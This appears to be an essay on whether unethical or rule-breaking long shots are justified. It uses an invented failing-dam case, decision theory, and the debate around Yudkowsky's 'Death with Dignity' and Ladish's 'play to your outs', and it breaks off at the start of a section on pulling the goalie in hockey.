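# Whether unethical or rule-breaking long shots are justified when they make success less reliable

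## The question and the terms it needs

A long shot is an act that helps only in a scenario the agent thinks improbable. Most long shots are harmless, such as buying a lottery ticket or applying for a job one is unlikely to get. But a person who expects a disaster and sees no good way to stop it may consider a lie, a theft, sabotage or an attack on somebody, because it would avert the disaster if one unlikely assumption were true. Decision theory, moral philosophy and criminal law are all relevant to such acts.

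The modern dispute about unethical or rule-breaking long shots began among people worried about artificial intelligence. On 1 April 2022 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published an essay on the forum LessWrong about how to behave if humanity will probably not survive AI. Part of the essay dealt with lying and other wrongdoing in a desperate cause. It drew more than 500 comments and at least one full-length reply. *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* shares Yudkowsky's aim but recommends a different frame of mind.

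### The failing dam

An invented case is easier to think about than the end of the world. In this one, a dam will fail within a year. The thousand people in the valley below cannot leave, so only a repair can save them. A repair team has a 10% chance of finding a fix in time. The team relies on the goodwill of the dam's owner, who lets it into the inspection tunnels, and of outside specialists, who help without pay.

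One of the team's engineers has another idea, an untried device that would hold the dam if the fault is of a certain rare kind. She puts the chance of that at 2%, and the device does nothing against any other fault. The owner will not pay for it on the present evidence, so the engineer considers forging inspection data to make the rare fault look like the real one. She does not know how likely the forgery is to be discovered, but if it is, the team loses its access and its helpers.

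Whether she should commit the forgery depends on two questions. The first is whether it would raise the overall chance of success, meaning the probability that the dam holds, averaged over all the scenarios according to how likely each one is. The second is whether the forgery would be morally permissible if it did. Enough facts would settle the first question without any moral judgment, but the answer is not obvious, because the forgery can help in only one scenario and can do damage in all of them.

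People treat the two questions as one. Someone who says "With a thousand lives at stake, anything goes" skips the first by assuming that the forgery would help the thousand. People who say "Lying always backfires" avoid the second, because they never have to decide whether a lie that did not backfire would be wrong. Answering one question does not settle the other. If the device were nearly certain to work and nobody would ever check the data, forging it would greatly raise the overall chance of success, but whether the forgery was permissible would still be open. If a member of the team went home to nurse a dying parent, the overall chance would fall, but few people would call it wrong.

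The two connect at one point. If the forgery lowers the overall chance of success, the engineer has lost her only excuse for it, and little is left to argue about. So it makes sense to take the question of chances first.

### Scenarios, odds and expected value

A scenario is one way the world may turn out to be. A long shot's favourable scenario is the improbable one in which it would help. For the engineer's device, that scenario is that the fault is of the rare kind. A probability is a number for how likely a scenario is. On the engineer's evidence, the rare fault has a probability of 2%, and everything else 98%. Reliability, by contrast, is how far success holds up across different scenarios. A method of shoring up the dam that worked tolerably against most kinds of fault would be more reliable than a device that worked perfectly against one.

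Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The team's 10% chance of finding a fix gives odds of 1 to 9, so failure is nine times as likely as success. The rare fault, at 2%, has odds of 1 to 49.

Log odds are the logarithm of that ratio. In base 2, even odds are 0, the team's odds of 1 to 9 are about −3.2, and every doubling of the odds adds exactly 1. Doubling the team's odds to 2 to 9 raises its chance from 10% to about 18%. Doubling odds of 1 to 999 also adds 1, but raises the chance only from 0.1% to about 0.2%. The scale appeals to people who think their cause is nearly lost, because it shows gains that look negligible in percentages. Yudkowsky's essay uses it, and *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* takes raising humanity's log odds of survival as the common goal. But anything that lowers the overall chance of success also lowers its log odds.

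Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the team's success would save a thousand people and its failure nobody, a 10% chance of success has an expected value of 100 lives. A flood wall that is certain to save 60 people has an expected value of 60 lives. Someone who cared only about expected lives saved would therefore back the team, even though the team will most likely save no one.

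If all that matters is whether the dam holds, expected value and overall chance of success rank every option the same way. The rankings can differ when an act has other bad effects. A forgery that slightly raised the chance of success but sent an innocent inspector to prison for it could have a lower expected value than doing nothing.

An option's expected value also differs from its chance of being the best option. In an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor, Jill, has three drugs for a patient's minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not completely cure it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but she cannot tell which is which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* works through the case with a full cure valued at 100, partial relief at 90 and death at −100. B and C then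 each have an expected value of 0, compared with 90 for A. Jill ought to prescribe A, even though she knows that one of the other drugs would be better.

Most people would also blame Jill if she prescribed B and happened to be lucky. The same goes for the engineer. If she forges the data and the fault does prove to be the rare one, her luck does not show that she chose well given what she knew. Both the forgery and drug B might turn out to have been the right thing. In one sense of "ought", which depends on the facts whether or not anyone knows them, Jill ought to give whichever drug is the cure, but that sense does not help someone who has to decide.

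### Consequences and constraints

Consequentialism is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. A consequentialist sees nothing wrong with forging data as such, but must count everything that follows from it. That includes whether the dam holds, what happens to the team locked out of the tunnels, and the owner's refusal to believe the next honest inspector. So a consequentialist need not endorse the forgery. People often mistakenly think otherwise because they count only the consequence the forger has in mind.

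Some consequentialists judge an act by its actual results and others by the results one could expect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* gives the example of Alice, who buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home; the bus crashes and the teenager dies. Alice acted wrongly if actual results are the standard, though nobody should blame her, and rightly if expected results are. The expected-results version is the one that helps with decisions about long shots, since the engineer has to act before she knows what the fault is.

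A standard of right action need not be a method for making decisions. Most consequentialists accept that people who try to calculate the best act case by case will often miscalculate, and would do better to follow ordinary rules. An engineer who believes that only consequences matter could, for that reason, refuse even to consider forging data.

A moral constraint is a prohibition that holds even when breaking it would do more good. The test that separates a constraint from a strong dislike of bad outcomes is whether someone should break the rule once to prevent more violations of it. Suppose two of the engineer's colleagues are each about to forge a report, and she could stop both by forging one herself. If forgeries are simply bad outcomes, she should forge the report, because one forgery is fewer than two. But if there is a constraint against forging, she should not, because her reason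 not to forge is stronger than any reason she has to prevent others from forging.

People who believe in constraints disagree about how much weight they have. Roman Catholic moral theology has traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person (McNaughton and Rawling, *Deontological ethics*, 2011). Other philosophers, called threshold deontologists, allow a constraint to be broken when nothing else will avert a catastrophe. If the threshold were 500 lives, for example, a forgery that was sure to save the thousand people in the valley would be permitted, but one that was sure to save two would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) presents these positions as the two most plausible replies a believer in constraints can give to cases of disaster. It also records a standing objection to the second, that nobody has a good explanation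 of why the threshold should be one number rather than another.

The word "sure" matters in that example, because nearly all the textbook cases about constraints assume that outcomes are certain. In the best known, a surgeon can kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others who will otherwise die, and readers are to suppose that the operations will succeed. The engineer's deception is certain, but the good it might do has a probability of 2%. The reverse is common in ordinary life. Someone who drives a friend to the airport does a certain small good at a remote risk of killing a pedestrian, and hardly anyone thinks that forbidden. A theory built for the surgeon's case does not automatically settle the engineer's case or the driver's.

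### Kinds of act

"Unethical or rule-breaking" covers very different acts. The engineer could threaten the dam's manager with a crowbar until he orders the device. She could forge the data, or take money from the owner's account to pay for the device. She could jam a sluice gate open at night to drain the reservoir without the owner's consent. Or she and her colleagues could announce that they will occupy the control room at noon on Monday, do so, and wait there for the police.

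Violence, on a narrow definition, is physical force that causes injury or is likely to. Writers on protest disagree sharply about whether damage to property also counts. On either a narrow or a wider definition, whether an act is violent is a poor guide to how much harm it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Civil Disobedience* gives Joseph Raz's example of a legal strike by ambulance workers, which may hurt far more people than a minor act of vandalism.

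Forging the data is a form of deception, specifically lying. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the most widely accepted definition, which is that to lie is to make a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A written report counts as a statement. If the fault turns out to be the rare kind, the report is true by accident, but the engineer has still lied because she did not believe what she wrote. She has also lied even if nobody believes the report. Theft is taking what belongs to someone else without consent. It doesn't require a false statement, though a thief usually makes some as well.

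Jamming the gate at night is secret sabotage. Among real protests, it most resembles tree-spiking, in which activists drive metal into trees. Their main aim is to prevent or delay logging, and any message to the public is secondary.

John Rawls defined civil disobedience as "a public, nonviolent, conscientious yet political act contrary to law", usually aimed at changing a law or policy. He added that those who engage in it act openly, give fair notice, and accept the legal penalty. *Civil disobedience* (2015), a short study of Rawls's treatment, calls this about as narrow a conception as one could find. Some philosophers require only that people own up afterwards, because activists who give notice that they will trespass on a nuclear base will be stopped before they get in. On that account, Edward Snowden committed civil disobedience when he secretly copied classified files from the US National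 Security Agency, leaked them, and then identified himself as the source.

For the dam, whether an act is secret or open matters more than whether it is violent or peaceful. A forgery works only if it stays hidden, and the team suffers if it is discovered. The people in the control room are acting openly. They may still annoy the owner into locking the tunnels, but the owner will know who is responsible and why they acted, and will have no new reason to doubt the team's data. Openness does not by itself make an act lawful, and how courts have treated such protesters' reasons is a separate matter.

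All these acts break rules, but breaking a rule isn't always wrong. Rosa Parks broke an unjust city ordinance in Montgomery, Alabama, that required Black passengers to give up their bus seats to white passengers. A smaller example at the dam would be an engineer who breaks site regulations by climbing a locked fence to read a gauge while the water is rising.

An act can also be wrong without breaking a rule. In a stock example from the literature on lying, John asks Mary, whom he is dating, whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, but she went out with him the night before. On the standard definition Mary has not lied, though a minority of philosophers would call it a lie because she meant to deceive. The engineer could similarly show the owner only the genuine readings from one wet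 week and let him conclude that the fault is the rare one. She would not break a regulation against false entries. But if the owner found out, he would feel as cheated as he would by a forgery, and the team might well lose its access just as fast.

A long shot can also be ethical and within the rules. The engineer could tell the owner that the device has a 2% chance of being the right one and ask him to pay for it anyway. Or she could build a cheap version at weekends with her own money. The device would be no more likely to work than before, but if it failed, the team would still have its 10%.

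## How a long shot can lower the overall chance of success

Some invented numbers show how the forgery at the dam could do more harm than good. Suppose that if the fault is the rare kind, forging the data raises the chance that the dam holds from 10% to 60%. The chance stays below 100% because the owner may not believe the report, or the device may arrive too late. If the fault is any other kind, the forgery only adds a risk. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that somebody discovers it, and that discovery ends the team's work for good. The chance that the dam holds then falls by a fifth, from 10% to 8%.

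| Scenario | Probability | Success without the forgery | Success with the forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault is the rare kind | 2% | 10% | 60% |
| Any other fault | 98% | 10% | 8% |
| Overall | 100% | 10% | 9.04% |

The bottom right figure is 2% of 60%, or 1.2%, plus 98% of 8%, or 7.84%, for a total of 9.04%. The forgery makes success six times as likely in one scenario and lowers the chance by only two percentage points in the others, but the overall chance is still lower than the 10% without the forgery. With a thousand people below the dam, the difference is nearly ten more expected deaths.

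Even if the forgery guaranteed success against the rare fault, the overall chance of success would be 2% plus 7.84%, or 9.84%, which is still lower than the team's original chance.

In general, let *p* be the probability of the favourable scenario, *G* the gain in the chance of success there, and *L* the loss everywhere else. The act raises the overall chance of success only if

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*.

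For the forgery, the left side is 2% of 50 points, or 1 point, and the right side is 98% of 2 points, or 1.96 points. The two sides are equal when *p* is *L*/(*G* + *L*), which here is 2/52, or about 3.8%. For the forgery to break even, the rare fault would have to be almost twice as likely as the engineer thinks. If the fault's probability were 5%, the forgery would raise the overall chance of success to 10.6%, so some gambles do pass the test.

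If the 2% stays the same, the forgery lowers her overall chance of success when the risk of discovery is above about one in ten. But she doesn't know how likely discovery is, so she can't tell whether the forgery would help or hurt, even if she is exactly right about the fault and the device.

Out of 10,000 dams like this one, 1,000 would hold without forgeries, and only 20 of those would have the rare fault. With forgeries, 904 would hold, and 784 of those would have some other fault. Even when engineers stake everything on the device, most of the dams that survive do so because of the ordinary repair work.

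### "If it can't work, we are lost anyway"

People who defend a desperate scheme usually leave out this calculation. They admit that the scheme depends on an unlikely assumption, but argue that they may as well suppose it is true, because everyone is lost if it is false. Once the engineer supposes this, she is comparing a 10% chance of success without the forgery to a 60% chance with it, and the forgery looks like an easy choice.

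Reasoning of this form is sometimes valid. In *The Pragmatic Justification of Induction*, Reichenbach gave the example of a physician who does not know whether an operation will save a gravely ill man, but knows that if there is any remedy, it is an operation, so the man should have it. Reichenbach used the case to defend induction, the practice of drawing conclusions about the future from past experience. He argued that nobody can prove induction will succeed, but that if any method of prediction can succeed, induction can.

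Shaffer (2017), in *Grounding Reichenbach's Pragmatic Vindication of Induction*, restated this defence using two rules from decision theory. The first is dominance, where one option does at least as well as another in every scenario and better in at least one. The operation dominates doing nothing because the patient would die without it whatever his condition, and with it he lives if his condition is operable. The second rule, minimax, is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. The forgery fails both rules. It does worse than honest work in 98% of cases, and its chance of success can be as low as 8%, while honest work always gives at least 10%.

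So the defence needs evidence that nothing else can work. Reichenbach pointed out that his physician's knowledge rests on past experience. Physicians have seen what happens to patients who do not have the operation. The engineer has no such record of repair teams always failing. Even if she had, it would show only that the valley needs something other than ordinary repair, and there might be several candidates. Reichenbach faced a similar problem, because other methods could in principle do the same job as induction. He preferred induction because it had the smallest risk. By that standard, the forgery would rank low among the engineer's options.

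In *Rejecting ethical deflationism*, Ross (2006) took up a more general question in moral philosophy: which ethical theory a person should act on when unsure which is true. He argued that the person should consider both how probable each theory is and how much the choice of act matters if it is true. A theory on which no act is better than any other can therefore be ignored, however probable it is. Philosophers have disputed this rule for choosing between ethical theories, but the equivalent for the dam is simple arithmetic. A scenario in which the engineer's choice makes no difference adds the same amount to the total whether she forges or not, so she can leave it out.

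The "lost anyway" defence fails because her choice still affects the chance of success in the other 98% of cases. It changes that chance by 2 percentage points there, compared with 50 if the fault is the rare kind. The effect is 25 times as large for the rare kind, but the other faults are 49 times as probable, so they matter more overall.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky's essay answers a series of questions from an imagined reader. In one, the reader has a clever scheme for saving the world and asks whether to act as if it will work, since everyone will die if it doesn't. Yudkowsky says no and gives several reasons, some much better than others.

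He says first that someone who plans around an assumption that is probably false has stepped out of reality and is living somewhere else. At the dam, an engineer who did this would stop taking the readings that bear on other faults, let the specialists go home and order parts that only her device needs. Not everyone who bets on a long shot makes this mistake. People buy fire insurance without believing that their house will burn down, and the engineer could write "2%" in her notebook, forge the data and keep working on the ordinary repair. But the "lost anyway" defence makes the mistake more likely, because accepting it means giving the likely scenarios no weight, which leaves her no reason to look for the damage she may be doing in them.

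Yudkowsky adds that people do not stop at one such assumption. When they get more bad news, they say that if it is true they are doomed, so they may as well assume it isn't. The engineer might learn that her device needs a part that usually takes fourteen months to arrive, and assume this one will come early. Then she might learn that the owner's insurer sometimes checks inspection data, and assume it won't this time. Five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, might each seem a tolerable risk, but all five are true only 0.03% of the time, or about once in 3,000.

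Yudkowsky concludes that if there were a good expected-value argument for risking everything on an improbable assumption, a person could use it exactly once. Taken literally, that is too strict, because two assumptions at 50% leave a 25% chance, which is better than one assumption at 10%. The assumptions may also be connected. If all five followed from a single fact about the dam, they could all be true together 20% of the time. The useful part of the advice is to keep multiplying the probabilities with each new assumption. Yudkowsky says that people who reason this way usually don't notice how many assumptions they have made. He cites no data for that, but it is plausible.

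Yudkowsky also objects that desperate schemes take resources away from efforts that do not depend on the assumption. If the team's chance of finding a fix is proportional to the hours it works, and the device takes up a fifth of those hours, then the 10% falls to 8% even if nobody forges anything. The harm depends on whose time is taken. Losing one engineer's weekends may barely affect the repair, while losing the only geologist's last month could set it back a great deal. He also thinks that the people who invent such schemes tend to brush aside counterarguments with "otherwise we're doomed", and that their plans deserve a heavy discount because they have never been tested.

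Most importantly, he expects that if humanity survives, it will be because something turned out easier than anyone had predicted, and people with resources and clear heads were in a position to use it. He does not expect this to happen, and he thinks most surprises will be bad, but he considers it much more likely than the particular miracle somebody is hoping for. At the dam, a retired surveyor might find the original drawings in an attic, or a dry spring might lower the water enough to expose the crack. But the drawings would be of little use to a team that had lost its access to the tunnels.

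This point can change the result of the calculation. Suppose that 7 of the team's 10 percentage points come from openings that nobody can yet identify. The engineer counts only the possible fixes she knows of, so she puts the team's chance at 3%. On her figures the forgery raises the overall chance from 3% to about 3.6%, so she forges the data. In fact she has lowered it from 10% to 9.04%. Her arithmetic was correct, but she left out the 7 points from unidentified openings, which the forgery also put at risk.

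Yudkowsky offers no evidence that rescues usually come from opportunities nobody foresaw, and it is hard to say what would count as evidence for an event that happens once. The engineer needs only the weaker claim that there are more possible repairs than she can name, which is nearly always true in a complicated job.

### Is the remaining chance already zero?

Most of this argument assumes that the team still has some chance of succeeding without the forgery. If it had none, the forgery would raise the overall chance from zero to 1.2%. The engineer would then be in the same position as Reichenbach's patient, at least in terms of the chances.

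The forgery can raise the overall chance of success even if the team's starting chance is above zero. With the same one-in-five risk of discovery and 60% success rate against the rare fault, it raises the overall chance if the team starts below about 5.6% and lowers it if the team starts above that. A team that started at 1% would nearly double its chance, to just under 2%.

That is awkward for Yudkowsky, because his essay is extremely pessimistic. He writes that doubling humanity's chance of survival would only take it "from 0% to 0%". If the chance is already that low, it is not obvious how a reckless scheme could lower it much further.

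Part of the answer is that Yudkowsky did not mean a literal zero. A colleague at his institute told confused readers in the comments that this was obvious, and that he would be astonished if Yudkowsky's real estimate were as low as one in a billion. Other people at the institute were less pessimistic. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers had put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. Five answers are too few to generalize about the institute, but they imply a 2% to 34% chance of avoiding catastrophe, which a long shot could lower.

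A better answer is that pessimism applies to the scheme too. Suppose the engineer decides that dams of this type are a thousand times harder to save than she had thought. The team's chance is then 0.01%. But if her device is also a thousand times less likely to save the dam, the forgery gives 0.06% against the rare fault and 0.008% against the others, for an overall chance of 0.00904%. The forgery still lowers the valley's chance by just under a tenth. The valley's poor odds are a reason for the scheme only if whatever lowers the team's chance doesn't also lower the scheme's.

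Sometimes there is reason to think a long shot could work where the ordinary plan would fail. For example, the tunnels might have flooded, which would end the ordinary repair but not affect a device on the outside wall. In that case, the engineer might be right that forging the data would raise the overall chance of success. Yudkowsky writes as though such schemes always fail, but his reasons support at most the claim that they usually do.

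The engineer also has to allow for being wrong about how bad things are. Suppose she is 80% sure that the team has no chance, but thinks there is a 20% chance that her more hopeful colleagues are right and the team's chance is 50%. Her overall estimate should then be 10%, all of it from the case where she is mistaken. That is also the case where the forgery would reduce the team's chance of success. People who feel sure that everything is lost tend to overlook this case because they consider only the situation they believe they are in.

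### Hail Mary strategies

In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked about "Hail Mary" strategies, named after the desperate long pass at the end of an American football game. The reader meant plans that people had earlier rejected as too risky, and wrote that a cornered rat should always fight. Yudkowsky asked whether the plans had serious downsides if they failed. He said he was much more cheerful about plans "that don't explode when the passes fail" and don't wipe out the possibilities that still had hope. The reader conceded that most of the plans did have serious downsides.

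This distinction concerns *L*, the loss outside the favourable scenario. If *L* is zero, any gain within that scenario raises the overall chance of success, however improbable the scenario. For example, the engineer could build the device at weekends with her own money. Without the owner's help it may well not be ready in time, so suppose it raises the chance of success against the rare fault only to 30%. The overall chance is then 0.6% plus 9.8%, or 10.4%. The weekend device is half as effective as the forged one against the rare fault, but it is still the better plan because its overall chance of success is more than a percentage point higher.

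Some of the other proposals in the thread risked only limited losses. One reader suggested standing for election in a small district on a programme that included not building dangerously powerful AI, then moving on to bigger districts if that worked. A trial in one or two districts would take four months at most. Another suggested research into time travel, arguing that in most bad outcomes it would only take researchers away from other work. It is good to ask first what would be lost if a plan failed, but diverting researchers is a real loss when there are few of them, and the losses from "harmless" long shots can add up.

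The reader who brought up the cornered rat also proposed larger measures, including mass propaganda, halting the supply chains for computer chips, and shunning people who work on making AI more capable. Yudkowsky asked whether these would succeed and whether the world would then be saved. The reader replied that they would buy time in which AI safety research might get lucky, but admitted that the odds were low. Yudkowsky answered that the plan was therefore to do something bad and almost certainly have everybody die anyway, even if it worked. He advised the reader not to damage the reputations of the people who were gathering resources and watching for an opportunity. The reader held that even a tiny gain in the odds would be worth it, which is a moral claim as well as a claim about probability.

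The reader had considered one probability, but Yudkowsky was asking for two, the chance that a scheme to gain time succeeds and the chance that the extra time makes the difference. Suppose the engineer forges data to persuade the owner to lower the reservoir, which would delay the failure by a month and raise the team's chance of success from 10% to 11%. Even if the owner is certain to believe her, a one-in-five risk of later discovery lowers that chance to 8.8%, assuming discovery would leave the team with no chance.

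Gaining time may still be a good aim. Another participant in the thread thought that serious harm might be worth considering if it secured the whole future, but much less obviously if it gained only three more years. People can also seek time openly. In 2024 MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over its research, and described honesty in that work as a good default.

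Risks that look small for one person become large when many people take them separately. If five engineers each forged data for a different rare fault, each with an independent one-in-five risk of discovery, all five forgeries would stay hidden only about a third of the time. The ordinary repair's chance of success would then fall from 10% to about 3.3%. The actual chance would be even lower, because the owner would have five reports that contradicted one another.

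### Log odds as a goal

Yudkowsky proposes replacing desperate schemes with a new aim, which he calls "dying with dignity". He measures dignity by humanity's log odds of survival, so each doubling of the odds adds one unit.

The reasons for this are mostly psychological. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds*, a short defence of the idea, observes that people who see no decent chance of success often do nothing. They could try to change their psychology, but that is hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but that false belief would distort others that depend on it and lead to bad predictions and decisions. Changing the goal from succeeding to improving the odds does less damage. An engineer who can take satisfaction in raising the dam's chance from 0.1% to 0.2% has less need to believe in the rare fault to stay motivated.

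Log odds also make it easier for optimists and pessimists to agree on what is worth doing. One commenter imagined that a big advance in AI safety might cut an optimist's estimate of the risk from 20% to 10%, and a pessimist's from 99% to 98%. In percentage points, the optimist sees ten times as much progress. In log odds they nearly agree, with gains of about 1.2 units for the optimist and 1.0 for the pessimist. Another commenter compared them to two survivors of a plane crash at sea who know that land lies to the west and can agree on how far they have swum, even though they disagree about how far away the land is.

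Maximising log odds for its own sake, however, can lead to incoherent choices. A commenter on the essay gave the example of choosing between a fixed 0.5% chance of survival and a coin flip between a 0.1% chance and a 1% chance. The coin flip gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so anyone who wants to survive should take it. But the log odds of 0.1% and 1%, in base 2, are about −9.96 and −6.63, which average −8.30, while the log odds of 0.5% are −7.64. Someone who maximised average log odds would turn down the coin flip and accept a lower chance of survival.

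Such a person might also refuse free information. Before the lottery is settled, the overall chance of 0.55% has log odds of −7.50. Finding out which chance applies would lower the average log odds to −8.30, even though knowing does no harm and might help. An engineer with this goal would therefore have a reason not to test the fault.

The same problem affects the decision about the forgery. The correct method is to calculate the overall chance of success first, then convert it to log odds. Calculated this way, the forgery lowers the log odds by about 0.16, from −3.17 to −3.33, and becomes worth doing once the probability of the rare fault exceeds 3.8%. If the engineer instead averages the log odds from each scenario, the forgery becomes worth doing only above about 8.6%. Between those two probabilities, an engineer who averaged log odds would reject a forgery that made the dam more likely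 to hold. Averaging on this scale is therefore biased against long shots, regardless of whether they work.

Yudkowsky replied by comparing the idea to gambling with a limited bankroll. A person who is offered a 51% chance of doubling all their money and a 49% chance of losing it should refuse if they expect more bets later. The bet has a positive expected value, but someone who took it ten times in a row would have about a 99.9% chance of going bankrupt. He said it makes sense to pursue gains in log odds in the short run if one expects many more chances for such gains and no single large one, but that the long-run goal is the plain probability of success.

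This answer is reasonable, but it reduces log odds to a rule of thumb, and the essay seemed to offer more than that. The commenter also argued that people who expected to keep gaining log odds should raise their estimate of survival before the gains arrived.

Equal gains in log odds can also differ greatly in how many lives they are expected to save. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 90% probability that the team's chance of saving the dam is 0.1% and a 10% probability that it is 50%. Some honest piece of work would double the odds in either case, a gain of one unit in log odds. It would be expected to save far more lives in the second case, where it raises the chance of success from 50% to 67%. About 95% of the work's expected benefit comes from that case. She would be right to choose her work mainly for the less likely case, as long as it does not ruin the team's chance in the other.

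### Playing to one's outs

Jeffrey Ladish shared Yudkowsky's goal but found the talk of dying demotivating. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he took his alternative from the card game Magic: The Gathering. *Playing Ahead Playing Behind* (2015), a strategy article from the game's publisher, Wizards of the Coast, defines an out as a card or situation that has to turn up for a player to win. A player who is losing should identify the outs and play as if one of them will come. In the article's example, a player called Craig faced certain defeat. He used a damage spell on his opponent, a move that could win the game only if he then drew the right card, and he drew it.

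Like Reichenbach's patient, Craig was going to lose anyway, so gambling couldn't lower his chance of success. He also knew what was in his deck. A player who knows that exactly four of 40 unseen cards would win the game knows there is a 10% chance of drawing one next.

Ladish said he was not telling people to assume that some unlikely clever scheme would work. He advised people who had no outs, or ways they could still win, to look for some by searching for better research ideas, finding very talented people, or working on policies that might slow a race between AI developers. He thought most crazy or violent plans were stupid and unlikely to succeed, and that his advice did not justify them.

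Several readers were still worried. One wrote that you do not know all your outs, the ways you could still win, and never will. A person can be wrong that a plan is an out at all, or that the outs they know of are a large share of those that exist. Such a person will think they are playing to their outs while ruining others they never noticed. Another reader added that one of a losing player's outs may be that the next few turns go less badly than expected. If so, ordinary sound play is usually better than a gamble.

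Ladish agreed that outs are hard to find and said he knew of none, though he was working on things a future out might require. He did not think the difficulty was a special weakness of his advice, since anyone trying to increase "dignity" also has to find something that works. He was more worried about people who had stopped looking for good plans than about people with dangerous ones. He mentioned a leading researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing Yudkowsky say every plan would fail.

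He also answered the charge that he was encouraging people to rely on comfortable assumptions. Any plan that succeeds will probably need several things to go right, he wrote, and it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to happen. This useful distinction counts against the forgery, because almost every way of saving the dam needs access to the tunnels and specialists who are still willing to help. An engineer who works to keep both is also relying on other things going right, but her work helps with nearly every kind of fault. The forgery puts that access and help at risk for a repair that works on only one kind.

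The reader who had written in capitals was partly persuaded. He expected the post to help most people, but thought it much easier to invent a plan that does enormous damage than one that solves the problem, so a few people who took the advice badly could outweigh many who took it well. If each good plan added a tenth of a percentage point to the chance of success and each destructive one subtracted five points, the advice would have to inspire more than fifty good plans for every bad one to improve the overall chance. Ladish replied that people drawn to rash, destructive plans tend to be bad at carrying them out, citing Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The sect failed to achieve its aims, but the attack killed more than a dozen people, so incompetence offers little protection against serious harm.

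## When a gamble raises the chance of success

The forgery at the dam lowered the overall chance of success, but some gambles raise it, including some that make the average result worse. This happens when only passing a threshold matters and the person deciding is on course to fall short.

Suppose engineers at another dam score repairs by the strength they add, and the dam will hold only if the repair scores at least 2. Their usual method averages 0, with a spread (standard deviation) of 1. If results follow a normal distribution, about two-thirds of them fall within one spread of the average. A newer method averages −0.5, but its spread is 2. At a third dam in better condition, repairs by either method score 3 points more.

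| Position | Method | Average | Spread | Chance of scoring at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind | Usual | 0 | 1 | 2.3% |
| Behind | Newer | −0.5 | 2 | 10.6% |
| Ahead | Usual | 3 | 1 | 84% |
| Ahead | Newer | 2.5 | 2 | 60% |

The chance of success depends on how many spreads lie between the average and the threshold. At the weaker dam, the usual method's average is two of its spreads below the threshold. The newer method's average is further below in points, at 2.5, but its spread is larger, so the gap is only 1.25 spreads. Its average could be as low as −2 without making success less likely than with the usual method. At the sounder dam, the average is already above the threshold, so the extra spread mostly increases the chance of falling below it.

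The forgery doesn't benefit from the same effect, even though the team in the valley is also behind and its dam also either holds or fails. Variance helps only when it is in the quantity that has to pass the threshold, such as the strength of a repair. The forgery makes the *chance* of success more variable, at 60% against one kind of fault and 8% against the rest. That variation doesn't help in itself, because the overall chance of success is just the weighted average of those chances, which is below 10%.

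Skinner (2011) worked out the trade-off for sport in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*. In one of his examples, a football team can choose a run that gains 3 yards with a 90% chance of success, a pass that gains 10 yards with a 25% chance, or a "Hail Mary" pass that gains 50 yards with a 2% chance. The run gains the most on average and the Hail Mary by far the least. But if the team needs 40 yards in four plays, four runs cannot gain enough, and four 10-yard passes would all have to succeed, which happens 0.4% of the time. Trying the Hail Mary up to four times works about 8% of the time.

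If the same team needs only 20 yards, it has to complete just two of four short passes. It has a 26% chance of doing that, while the long pass still has an 8% chance of success. So a team that is behind should take more risk, but not necessarily the biggest risk available. Skinner also points out that when many plays remain, a team does best to maximise its average, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. Such gambles therefore make sense mostly near the end of a game.

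### Bold play

The classic result on desperate gambling comes from the 1965 book *How to Gamble If You Must*, by the mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage. A gambler makes even-money bets and has to keep betting until she either reaches a fixed sum or goes broke. In "bold play", she always bets everything she has, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. They proved that when the odds are against her, no other strategy gives her a better chance of reaching it. Siegrist (2025), in *Statistics and Gambling, Part 2*, adds that some other strategies do equally well.

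Suppose she has 25 dollars, needs 100, and bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where 18 of the 38 pockets are red. Playing boldly, she bets 25 dollars and then 50, and has to win both times. The chance is 18/38 squared, or 22%. If she bets one dollar at a time, her chance is about 0.03%, or one in 2,900. That figure comes from a formula in an earlier exposition by Siegrist, *How to Gamble If You Must*, named after the book. With *p* the chance of winning a bet and *q* the chance of losing it, a gambler who starts with *x* dollars and bets one at a time reaches *a* dollars with probability

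((*q*/*p*)^*x* − 1) / ((*q*/*p*)^*a* − 1).

The difference is so large because a gambler loses, on average, about five cents of every dollar she stakes at the wheel. The bold gambler stakes about 49 dollars in all before she wins or goes broke, while the cautious one stakes about 474 and so loses more on average.

If the odds are slightly in the gambler's favour, cautious play is more likely to succeed. With a 51% chance of winning each bet, one-dollar bets turn 25 dollars into 100 about 64% of the time, while bold play does so 26% of the time. Someone tempted by a desperate measure therefore needs to know whether ordinary effort is more like a favourable game or an unfavourable one. If each further week of honest work on the dam makes a repair more likely, the team is in something like the favourable game, even though its overall chance of success is low.

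The result also depends on the gambler having no use for less than 100 dollars. If 25 dollars would buy her dinner and she is free to leave, she may be better off leaving. Even if she needs the full 100 dollars, *Subfair red-and-black with a limit* proves that bold play is not always best when the casino limits the size of bets.

### Pulling the goalie

In ice hockey, a team that is losing near the end of a game may replace its goalkeeper with a sixth attacker, leaving its net empty. Asness and Brown (2018), in *Pulling the Goalie*, used figures from the 2015–16 National Hockey League (NHL) season to calculate when a team should take this gamble.

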